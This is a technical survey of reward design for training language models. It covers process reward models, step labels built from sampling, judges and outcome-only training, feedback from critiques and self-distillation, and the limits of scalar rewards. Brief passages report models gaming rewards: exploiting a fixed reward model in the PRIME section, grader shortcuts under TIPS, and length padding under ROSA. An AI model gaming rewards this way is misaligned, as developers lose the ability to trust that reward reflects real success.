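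Sampling can score steps without annotators. A language model continues a partial solution several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 succeed, the score is 0.75. A developer can use that fraction as a soft label, or use a hard label that counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this method takes about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

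Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used a binary search to reduce the sampling needed to find a mistake. Their program samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation succeeds, the program looks for the mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A 64-step solution needs about six rounds of sampling instead of 64. The method produced more than 1.5 million labels without human annotators.

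Eight samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the true chance is 0.75. More samples reduce this error, but the score still depends on which model writes the continuations. A weak model may fail after a valid step, and a strong one may recover from a false step. The false count in the example scores 0.75 because the model usually recovers from it, and its hard label would be "correct".

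Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven sampling models with human labels. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did no better than mathematical models with 1.5 billion. The researchers then used a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and counted these as failures. Agreement rose for all seven sampling models, to between 67% and 71%.

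Xie and colleagues regard the score's dependence on the sampler as a defect because a step's validity shouldn't change with the model that continues it. They are right if the score is supposed to measure validity. But a chance of success always depends on the policy, and a developer who wants a potential function for reward shaping should prefer estimates from the policy in training, since they show where that policy is likely to fail.

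### Filtering by agreement with a judge

A language model can also judge each step directly. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, trained PRMs on labels from sampling, from such a judge and from the people who labelled PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, in which a PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions, so a PRM can't do well by approving everything.

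| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the fewest labels, but it had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 tests checking only final answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a right answer reached through a false step. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, but the explanation is also relevant to OpenAI's 2023 results, which relied on the same kind of test.

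They then kept only the solutions, about 40%, for which sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels. With a larger filtered set, their final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also filtered by agreement, but used sampling to estimate how each step changed the chance of success. It divided the chance after a step by the chance before it, and labelled the step good if the ratio was at least 0.8. In the example, step 1 has a ratio of 0.5 and fails, while step 2 has a ratio of 3 and passes. A judge checking whether each step is valid would disagree with both labels. The filter discards any solution with a disagreement, and it removed about 51% of solutions.

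Keeping only the labels on which two imperfect methods agree makes those labels more trustworthy, but it also changes which solutions are used to train the process reward model (PRM). Either filter would discard a solution in which the policy makes a mistake and then corrects it. The remaining training data may therefore contain few examples of self-correction, which is common in reasoning models.

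Formal tools can label steps exactly for some problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FOVER, a method that labels each step using programs that check logic and proofs. Like other formal checks, it works only where a program can interpret the reasoning.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues found a way to obtain step rewards without labelling any steps. They train an outcome reward model whose score for a completion y is

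r(y) = β · log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_φ is the language model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point. Training raises this score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score splits into one term per token. If β is 0.05, a token scores about +0.07 when its probability under π_φ is four times its probability under π_ref, and about −0.07 when it is a quarter.

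At any point in the text, the running total of these terms equals an average of the final scores over all the ways π_ref might continue, with extra weight on high scores. The total therefore estimates future success, and each token's term is the change in that estimate. But the equality holds even if the model's own scores are wrong, so it doesn't guarantee that the terms will locate real mistakes.

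In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train a policy with a method called PRIME. In each round, the policy writes several completions per problem and a program checks the answers. PRIME updates the reward model on the results, then combines its token rewards with the outcome reward to update the policy. Updating the reward model every round matters because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed one.

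PRIME needed 40% as many training steps as outcome reward alone to reach the same training reward, though each step took about 28% longer. After 240 steps, average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without it. These gains are useful, but they may not come from locating errors better. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward model of this type scored only about 24 or 25, depending on the scoring method, on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find errors in reasoning.

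A comparison by Cui and colleagues points the same way. They tried using the running total, v, as a baseline, and they tried using its changes as rewards. If R is the outcome reward, the advantages at token t are

as a baseline: R − v(before t)

as rewards: R + v(end) − v(before t)

The second version worked much better. Because the sum telescopes, the two versions differ only by v(end), the reward model's score for the whole completion, which is the same for every token. The improvement in that experiment therefore came from a second grade for the whole text, not from finer credit for individual steps.

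The extra term also means PRIME isn't pure potential-based shaping, which would set v(end) to 0. If the reward model scores some right answers higher than others, that can change which policy is best.

### Graders that reason before they score

The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number. A generative PRM first writes out its reasoning about the step. Zhao and colleagues built one that writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and then answers "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability of "yes". To check the false count in the example, a program could list the multiples of 3 and count 33 of them. The developer can also sample several analyses and average their scores. With this extra computation, a 7-billion-parameter version trained on only 23,000 examples beat Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench.

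Those examples still needed step labels. In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues removed this requirement with a method called TIPS (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*). The grader reads a solution and writes a chain of thought, a label for each step and a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives every token in this output the same advantage, so training also changes the reasoning and the step labels, although the reward never depends on whether the step labels are correct.

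This works because checking the steps is often the best way to reach the right verdict. Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the grader's chain of thought must reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is the uncertainty about the true verdict D before the grader starts reasoning, given only its initial reading R of the solution. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain if the grader knew all the correct step labels Y. Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first, which makes the first term 1 bit. If the grader's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is about 0.47 bits. If the third is 0.1 bits, the chain of thought must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

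TIPS used 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions to raise a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 79 without special training, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. An implicit reward model of the kind used in PRIME, trained on 197,000 solutions, scored only 41.5. Written reasoning was essential to TIPS, as Fan and colleagues found when they trained a non-reasoning version of the model. Its score rose by 13.9 points when it reasoned before labelling, but by only 0.7 when it output just the labels.

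TIPS can also teach a grader to take shortcuts. One older model's verdicts improved steadily, but its step labels got better and then worse, probably because it had learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the mistake. The gains were smaller on tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns, where the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An attempt at such a task may fail because the model never looked something up, even if every step it took was reasonable. The steps are then less informative about the outcome, which makes the third term in the formula larger.

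Sampling, PRIME and TIPS provide cheap step labels, but all three need solutions whose outcomes someone has already checked. This limits how far such labels can support the case for process reward. Where nobody can check the result, developers still need people or a language-model judge to assess the steps directly.

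## The view that feedback should be richer than a number

A judge who finds a false step can usually explain what is wrong with it, but a step score is only a number. Suppose one completion for the sum of the multiples of 3 up to 100 miscounts them and another gets 33 × 51 wrong. Both earn 0 for the final answer, although the two errors need different corrections. Supporters of richer feedback want to train the policy on the explanation, which might be an error message, the output of a failed test, or a critique by a person or another model.

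### How much a grade can carry

The easier a grade is to predict, the less information it carries. If a share p of attempts succeed, a pass/fail grade carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when half of all attempts succeed, 0.81 bits when a quarter do, and 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. At a 1% success rate, a success is surprising and carries about 6.6 bits, while a failure carries only about 0.01. The policy then needs about 12 attempts, on average, for every bit.

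*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) applies this limit to training. However good the grader is, a grade can't provide more information about the correct steps than it contains.

The bound applies to pass/fail grades. A grade from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, and an error message could carry hundreds, though many of them may have nothing to do with the mistake. Training can still work under a low bound. DeepSeek's 5.3 million grades could carry at most about two-thirds of a megabyte, yet they were enough to train R1-Zero, probably because pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed. The bound matters most on problems that the policy almost never solves.

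### Different errors with the same score

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a score doesn't distinguish between errors that need different corrections. In their example, a model must solve 2x + 5 = 13. One attempt continues with 2x = 13 + 5, and another jumps straight to x = 3. A step grader gives both 0.2. For the first, a grader could explain in writing that the 5 was moved across with the wrong sign. Written feedback can still miss the main error, though. Their comment on the second attempt is that the intermediate algebra is missing, when the larger problem is that the answer is wrong and x should be 4.

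They say the mapping from reasoning to scores is many-to-one because reasoning has many dimensions while a score has one. That explanation is incomplete, because a single number can still encode the type of mistake. A grader could, for example, give 0.21 for every sign error and 0.22 for every skipped step. But the training algorithm would then reward a skipped step slightly more than a sign error. The number also couldn't supply a correction that the policy hadn't written.

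STRIDE, the paper's training method, uses comments to find such corrections. A second model, the verifier, comments on each step of the policy's solutions. When every attempt at a problem fails and the verifier correctly judges the solution wrong, STRIDE finds the first step the verifier criticised. If that is step 4, the policy tries again from steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the verifier's earlier comments in its prompt. A program checks whether the new answers are right, and GRPO updates the policy using only that result. If bad comments make every new attempt fail, all the grades are equal and the policy doesn't change.

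On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 74.6% with GRPO and 84.6% with STRIDE. With as much computing time as STRIDE, GRPO reached at most 75.2%. An earlier method, TANGO, which turns the comments of a similarly accurate verifier into step scores, reached 81.4%. When the model restarted from the same points as in STRIDE but without comments, it reached 79.1%, so the restarts account for nearly half of STRIDE's gain over GRPO and the comments for the rest.

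### Self-distillation step by step

STRIDE uses words to produce better attempts and then grades those attempts with a number. A more direct approach turns the words into a target for every token. It builds on distillation, in which a model called the student learns to match the predictions of a stronger model, the teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both. Its predictions after reading feedback serve as the teacher for its predictions without feedback. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

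1. The policy writes several completions for a problem.
2. A program checks each one and returns text. For a failed computer program, the text might report a division by zero on line 73 and give the input that caused it.
3. The software writes a longer prompt for each failed completion. It adds a successful completion from the same group if there is one, and otherwise the error message.
4. The model reads the longer prompt followed by its original completion. At each position, the software records the probabilities that the model now gives to the possible next tokens. The model writes nothing new.
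5. The update moves the policy's predictions for the original prompt towards the recorded ones.

The advantage of a token is the logarithm of its probability with feedback divided by its probability without it. Suppose a completion for the multiples of 3 gives the count as 34, and the feedback is that the count is wrong. The probabilities might change like this:

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
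|---|---|---|---|
| 34, as the count (written) | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| 33, as the count (not written) | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.92 |
| 51, as the average (written) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Unlike GRPO, SDPO does not change the probability of the correct average, and it raises the probability of 33 even though the policy wrote 34. In practice, it computes advantages for the 100 most probable tokens at each position.

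During an update, the software holds the teacher's predictions fixed. Otherwise the model could close the gap between the two sets of predictions by learning to ignore the feedback. The teacher also has to change slowly between updates. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest policy as the teacher, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on programming problems was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher that never changed and up to 50.6% with one that changed slowly.

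### What SDPO gained, and from what

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the checker returned only pass or fail. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The only extra material in SDPO's prompts was the policy's own successful completions, so richer feedback from outside can't explain this gain. But after five hours of training, GRPO was ahead in biology for both models they trained.

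They then used 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that adds new problems over time. The policy received error messages based on a random half of the tests, and the full set determined its score. An 8-billion-parameter model started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many completions.

To find out which feedback mattered, they trained the model with different material in the longer prompt. The model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Error messages were therefore useful, but slightly less so than successful solutions.

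Another test separated the effect of richer feedback from the effect of assigning credit token by token. The researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each completion, so that every token in it received the same number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Some of the improvement therefore came from basing the number on more information, and that part isn't evidence against scalar rewards as such.

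SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It beat GRPO by a large margin on the bigger models but only a small one on the smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A weak model may be unable to work out from an error message which line to change.

### Learning before the first success

A policy can learn from error messages before its first success, which it cannot do from a pass/fail reward. Hübotter and colleagues therefore tested whether SDPO could find solutions sooner by training on one problem at a time. They chose nine programming problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving even once in 64 attempts.

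They compared SDPO with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with a long conversation in which the model kept reading feedback on its earlier attempts. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to have a 22% chance of finding a solution, which is the source of the paper's claim of three times fewer attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, repeated sampling in 41.5% and the conversation in 35.6%.

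On an easier set of 19 problems, SDPO needed about 2.4 times fewer attempts to reach a 67% chance of success. Both sets include only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved, and nine problems are too few to establish a general speed-up. Still, SDPO solved one problem after 321 attempts, while neither alternative solved it in 2,750.

On 78% of the problems, the starting model never produced a correct solution, even with the feedback in its prompt. But its revised predictions were good enough to guide many small updates that together led to a solution.

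### Learning from a critic

An error message is often still available when someone uses a model, but a teacher's comments usually aren't. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model with critiques but measured how well it did on its first attempt, without one. The model had 8 billion parameters, and a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques.

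In their first method, the policy answers, reads the critique and answers again. The update then makes good second answers more probable as responses to the original prompt. Each second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Subtracting the second answers' average instead would stop the learning whenever the critiques made every second answer right. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and all eight second answers are. Subtracting the second answers' average of 1 would give each second answer an advantage of 0, while subtracting the first answers' average of 0.25 gives each +0.75.

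Song and colleagues' second method keeps ordinary reinforcement learning over both answers and also trains the policy to predict the critique. They argue that this helps on hard problems because every failure comes with a critique. If only a fraction ε of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the gradient reliably from the reward alone takes on the order of 1/ε attempts.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers with a critique | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
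|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about liars) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

These scores are all for first answers. On the puzzles in the table, the two new methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy, but on competition mathematics they gained a few points. On a creative writing test scored from 1 to 10, GRPO scored 6.83, learning from second answers scored 8.80, and predicting critiques scored 8.40. Ordinary GRPO over two answers usually did no better on first answers than GRPO over one, so having critiques in the prompt during training was not enough.

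Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Learning from second answers then worked much less well, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the second try. The critic was about 30 times as large as the policy, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from the larger model. These experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain with a critic no stronger than the policy.

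### When a better teacher makes the policy worse

Self-distillation assumes that moving towards a better-informed teacher improves the policy. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail even if the teacher earns more on average. Their example has three possible answers. The last two columns below show the result of one small, idealised step, first with SDPO's basic objective and then with DistIL, the method they propose instead:

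| Answer | Reward | Policy | Teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The policy gives the mediocre answer nine times the teacher's probability, so SDPO's objective sharply lowers that answer's probability. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, which was already common. If the teacher never changed, further steps would eventually bring the policy to the teacher's 0.325. In self-distillation, though, the teacher usually changes along with the policy, so a temporary loss may affect the next target.

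In a second example, about credit for early decisions, a policy chooses a, b or c, then chooses again, and earns 1 only if its first choice was b. At the start, the policy and the teacher both make the first choice at random. If that choice is b or c, their probabilities for the second choice also match. If it is a, the policy can't fully match the teacher's probabilities for the second choice, because its parameters always give b and c equal probabilities there.

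The two sets of predictions for the first choice are the same, so token-by-token credit leaves that choice unchanged and the average reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient also counts the disagreement that choosing a leads to later, so it lowers the probability of a from 1/3 to 1/5. That leaves 2/5 each for b and c, and the average reward rises to 2/5.

The example proves that token-by-token credit can miss the later effects of a choice, but not that counting those effects always helps. The teacher earns only 1/3 here, and the policy could earn 1/2 by never choosing a. If the task rewarded a instead of b, the same full gradient would lower the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5. Disagreement with the teacher is useful as a warning only if it tends to come after bad choices.

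DistIL adapts DAgger, in which an expert advises a learner on situations the learner reaches on its own. It changes SDPO in two ways. It raises each token's probability in proportion to the teacher's probability for that token, so a small step produces a mixture of the policy and the teacher. It also passes disagreement at later tokens back to the earlier tokens that led there. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small enough step improves the policy whenever the teacher is better on average. The proof assumes an idealised update, a policy flexible enough to move towards the teacher, and a fixed distribution over the situations the policy encounters.

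In their tests on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On programming, DistIL's lead over SDPO was smaller, 48.2% to 46.7%. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 738 very hard maths problems, with reference solutions as feedback. There were no successful attempts for GRPO to learn from, so the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 50.3%. It fell to 49.6% with SDPO and rose to 55.3% with DistIL.

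Dense credit can also go to the wrong words. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a programming example in which SDPO rewarded stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" as strongly as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, CREDIT, puts a different problem in the teacher's prompt, keeps the completion and feedback the same, and reduces the credit for tokens that remain probable. CREDIT had the best overall results in their comparison with SDPO and GRPO, but added little where SDPO already did well.

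### Critiques that end in a score

A critique can also improve a grade without reaching the policy. Some reward models write a critique of a whole completion before returning one number, just as some PRMs reason before they score a step. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents one called LatentRM. One part of it writes criteria and assesses each completion against them. A second part reads the completions and the assessment and scores each completion.

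The two parts train together on completions whose correct ranking is known. The critiques are themselves trained with a single-number reward, the log-probability that the scorer gives to the correct ranking after reading the critique. If the scorer gives the correct ranking of two completions a probability of 75% after one critique and 60% after another, the rewards are −0.29 and −0.51. Subtracting their average gives advantages of about +0.11 and −0.11, so training makes the more useful critique more probable.

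Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three other designs on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better completion:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a critique | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Critique with a written score | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Critique and scorer, with separate training goals | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% |

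Most of the improvement over a plain score came from letting the scorer read a critique at all. LatentRM's lead over the version with separate training goals is small, and each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also used the reward models to train policies. In length-corrected comparisons, another language model preferred the LatentRM policy to the plain-score policy 58.5% of the time, and to the policy trained on written scores 51.5% of the time, which is close to even.

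These critiques help the grader judge more accurately, which reduces reward misspecification. But the policy still receives only the score, so two completions that fail for different reasons can earn the same reward. LatentRM may help a lot when the grader overrates polished nonsense, but it helps much less when the policy fails every attempt at a problem and gets nearly the same low score each time.

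### New goals or faster learning

Rich feedback might let a developer specify goals that no reward can express, or it might only help a policy learn goals that a reward already expresses. In STRIDE and in Song and colleagues' methods, a scalar reward still defines success, and the aim is still to maximise its expected value. The verbal feedback changes which answers the policy tries and what it learns from them. This helps the policy learn the same goal faster, or learn it at all when it would otherwise never find a first success.

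Shen and colleagues connect SDPO to the same idea. If the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with Bayes' rule, a token's advantage measures how much that token raises the predicted probability of the feedback. For a grade of "pass", this is the change in the logarithm of the chance of success, so a token that raises the chance from 25% to 75% gets an advantage of log 3, or about 1.10. Shen and colleagues identify this as potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus that can speed up learning without changing the goal. The interpretation fits error messages less well. A token that makes an error more likely also makes the error message easier to predict, which would give the token a positive advantage, but SDPO is supposed to discourage such tokens.

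With open-ended comments, SDPO can train a policy on a requirement that nobody has written as a reward. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback, the model's predictions changed only at the few tokens that set the end of the range. A developer could have specified the same requirement with a test that fails whenever n appears in the output. With the comment, she didn't have to foresee the problem or write the test, which is a practical advantage, but a scalar reward could still express the goal.

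Comments on individual completions also don't help with goals that depend on the policy's overall behaviour, such as a limit on average length. A critic who sees many answers could write that they are too long on average, but the software could respond to the same average by raising a numerical penalty on length.

A drawback of using words as the target is that what the policy learns depends on how the model interprets them. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the expected reward, and that misleading feedback may prevent learning. If the model misunderstands a comment, SDPO's objective does not correct the error. Adding GRPO's advantages to SDPO's ties the update to a measured outcome again. In their tests, this combination clearly helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on an 8-billion-parameter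 one.

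## Which limits remain when the reward reads the whole text

Many goals that a Markov reward cannot express are easy to reward in a language model, because the grader can read the whole completion. If everything the developer cares about appears in that one completion, the proofs that depend on the reward not seeing the history no longer apply.

### Two phrasings of one question

Mathematicians disagree about whether 0 is a natural number. Suppose a developer doesn't mind which convention a model follows, but wants it to give the same answer to "Is 0 a natural number?" and "Do the natural numbers include 0?". This is nearly the two-state task of Abel and colleagues, with the two phrasings in place of the music robot's rooms.

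If one prompt contains both questions, a program can return a reward of 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. This rewards exactly the right combinations, yes–yes and no–no.

If two people ask the questions in separate conversations, the program scores each answer alone. Let p be the probability that the model says yes to the first phrasing and q the probability that it says yes to the second. Whatever the scores are, their expected total has the form

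a + b·p + c·q

whereas the probability that the answers match is

p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

No choice of a, b and c produces the product p·q. Scores that favour yes on both phrasings make yes–yes the best policy, but they rank no–no below both mismatched policies. Abel and colleagues proved their result for deterministic policies, and the formula shows that choosing answers at random doesn't help.

The developer could pick a convention and reward it, which is easy for one question but harder for thousands on which she has no view. Alternatively, the training software could sample an answer to each phrasing and reward the pair if they match. If the model says yes to the second phrasing with probability q, saying yes to the first earns q on average and saying no earns 1 − q. When q is 70%, training pushes the model towards yes on the first phrasing. The value of an answer now depends on what the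 model says in another conversation, so no score on a single completion can capture it. Two matching wrong answers also earn the full reward, so a question with a right answer needs a separate check for correctness.

### Ten good answers and no reason to vary

Another limit remains even when there is only one prompt. The expected reward for that prompt is

J = π(y₁) · R(y₁) + π(y₂) · R(y₂) + …

with one term for each possible completion. This is a weighted average of the rewards, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. A policy that always writes the highest-scoring completion is therefore at least as good as any other. Policies that choose at random can tie with it but never beat it.

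Suppose people ask a model to suggest a name for a bakery. The developer likes ten names equally and wants the model to choose evenly among them. If all ten earn 1, choosing evenly and always writing the first name both earn 1 on average. If one name earns more than the others, always writing that name earns more than choosing evenly. So no reward that scores completions one at a time can make choosing evenly the only best policy. The developer likes the ten names equally but prefers an even mixture of them to any single name, which violates the independence axiom.

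Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies tie for best under a pass/fail reward. Some repeat a single right answer, and others keep all the variety of the starting model. How training proceeds determines which one the model learns.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training leads to repetition. They analyse a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each outcome and follows the slope of the expected reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, then changes at the rate

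d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is the advantage. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but the more probable one has the larger product, so it pulls further ahead. Suppose a policy starts with 30% on one good answer, 20% on another and 50% on a bad one. Solving the equations gives:

| Probability of a good answer | Favourite's share of the good answers |
|---|---|
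| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they say that this collapse is inevitable whatever the algorithm. An update that changed each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage would leave the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers unchanged.

To correct this, they divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If five of eight completions suggest one good name, one suggests another and two fail, each completion with the common name receives 1.6 and the one with the rare name receives 8, so the total for each name is 8. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. On a four-dimensional grid, the difference between the two methods was much smaller.

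With this correction, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. That is a drawback if poor answers earn partial credit, because a hundred poor answers with a reward of 0.1 each would together be as probable as ten good answers with a reward of 1 each.

### Uncertain rewards and sets of answers

A person who asks for a bakery name has tastes that the prompt doesn't reveal. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats variety as a sensible response to this uncertainty. Its method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards, samples a set of n completions, and counts only the best completion in the set under each reward.

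Suppose each of the ten names is the favourite of a tenth of users. There are then m = 10 equally likely rewards, each of which pays 1 for one name and 0 for everything else. If the policy writes name i with probability p_i, the objective is the average over the ten names of

1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ

which is the chance that at least one completion in the set suits the user. With sets of two, a policy that always writes the same name scores 0.1, and one that chooses evenly scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

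GX-Chen and colleagues prove that under these conditions the even choice is the only best policy for any n of at least 2. Raising p_i improves the objective at the rate

(n/m) · (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

which falls as p_i grows. If one name were more probable than another, moving some probability to the rarer name would help, so at the best policy all ten must be equal. The proof needs both the sets and the several rewards. With n = 1 the rate is the same at every p_i, and the objective is an ordinary expected reward again. With only one reward, always writing its favourite name is a best policy however large the set is.

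ROSA credits each completion with the set's best score minus the best score the set would have without that completion. Suppose a set contains one name twice and a second name once. Removing either copy of the repeated name leaves the best score unchanged, so both copies get zero credit, while the second name gets credit under the reward that favours it. The repeated name would have earned credit if it had appeared only once. The same text can therefore earn different credit in different sets, which is how ROSA avoids the limit on single-completion scores.

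If the rewards aren't equally likely, the mixture depends on the size of the set. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of users favour three names. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula gives a best policy that writes those names 61%, 35% and 3% of the time with sets of two, and 38%, 33% and 29% of the time with sets of eight. A developer who wants the mixture to match users' tastes therefore can't just use those users' percentages as the weights.

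GX-Chen and colleagues criticise bonuses for variety because they can rank a varied, less accurate policy above a more accurate one. They say that ROSA ranks such policies correctly, but it can make the same mistake. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, each accepts a different answer, and the policy writes two answers at a time. A policy that always writes the same good answer scores 0.5. One that writes each good answer 30% of the time and a useless answer 40% of the time scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The best policy under ROSA never writes the useless answer, but training may stop before reaching that policy.

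For their main language-model test, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH problems. They used four equally likely rewards, and each gave 1 for a right answer within its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The model trained in the ordinary way wrote mostly in the 400 to 1,600 range. The models trained with ROSA wrote in all four ranges and solved about as many problems.

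ROSA can produce the kind of variety that the rewards specify, but that variety may not be useful. In one published example, a model simplified (1 + 2i)6 − 3i in 196 characters. In another attempt, it used 4,245 characters to reach the same answer, mostly repeating the calculation and making general remarks about complex numbers. The rewards increased with length, so padding was enough to raise them.

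A second experiment used a panel of eight judges, each of which rewarded answers that matched its own target. Either six, three or only one of the judges had the right target, and the learner didn't know which. ROSA coped better with this noise than ordinary training and two cautious methods, one of which used the lowest of the eight scores. Models trained this way also did better on AIME 2025, measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. This measure is more useful to someone who can check several answers than to someone who will see only one.

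In some cases a model can't learn anything from ordinary training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a tiny model to write whole numbers under two opposite rewards. One gave +1 if every number had the same parity as the last number in the prompt and −1 if every number had the opposite parity, and the other reversed the signs. The two rewards averaged zero for every text, so ordinary training left the model unchanged. With ROSA, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer.

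A developer who wants ten different names can also ask the model for all ten in one completion and use an ordinary reward that gives credit for each new name. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this requires special prompts, a model that reliably follows the format, and long completions.

### What a drift penalty makes possible

The argument from weighted averages assumes that training maximises only expected reward. A drift penalty adds a term containing the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities, so the objective is no longer linear in those probabilities. Its single best policy is stochastic and proportional to π_ref · e^(R/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a model trained with such a penalty can't collapse, because the best policy gives every output a probability above zero.

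A developer can also work backwards from the distribution she wants. If she sets

R(y) = β · log( target(y) / π_ref(y) )

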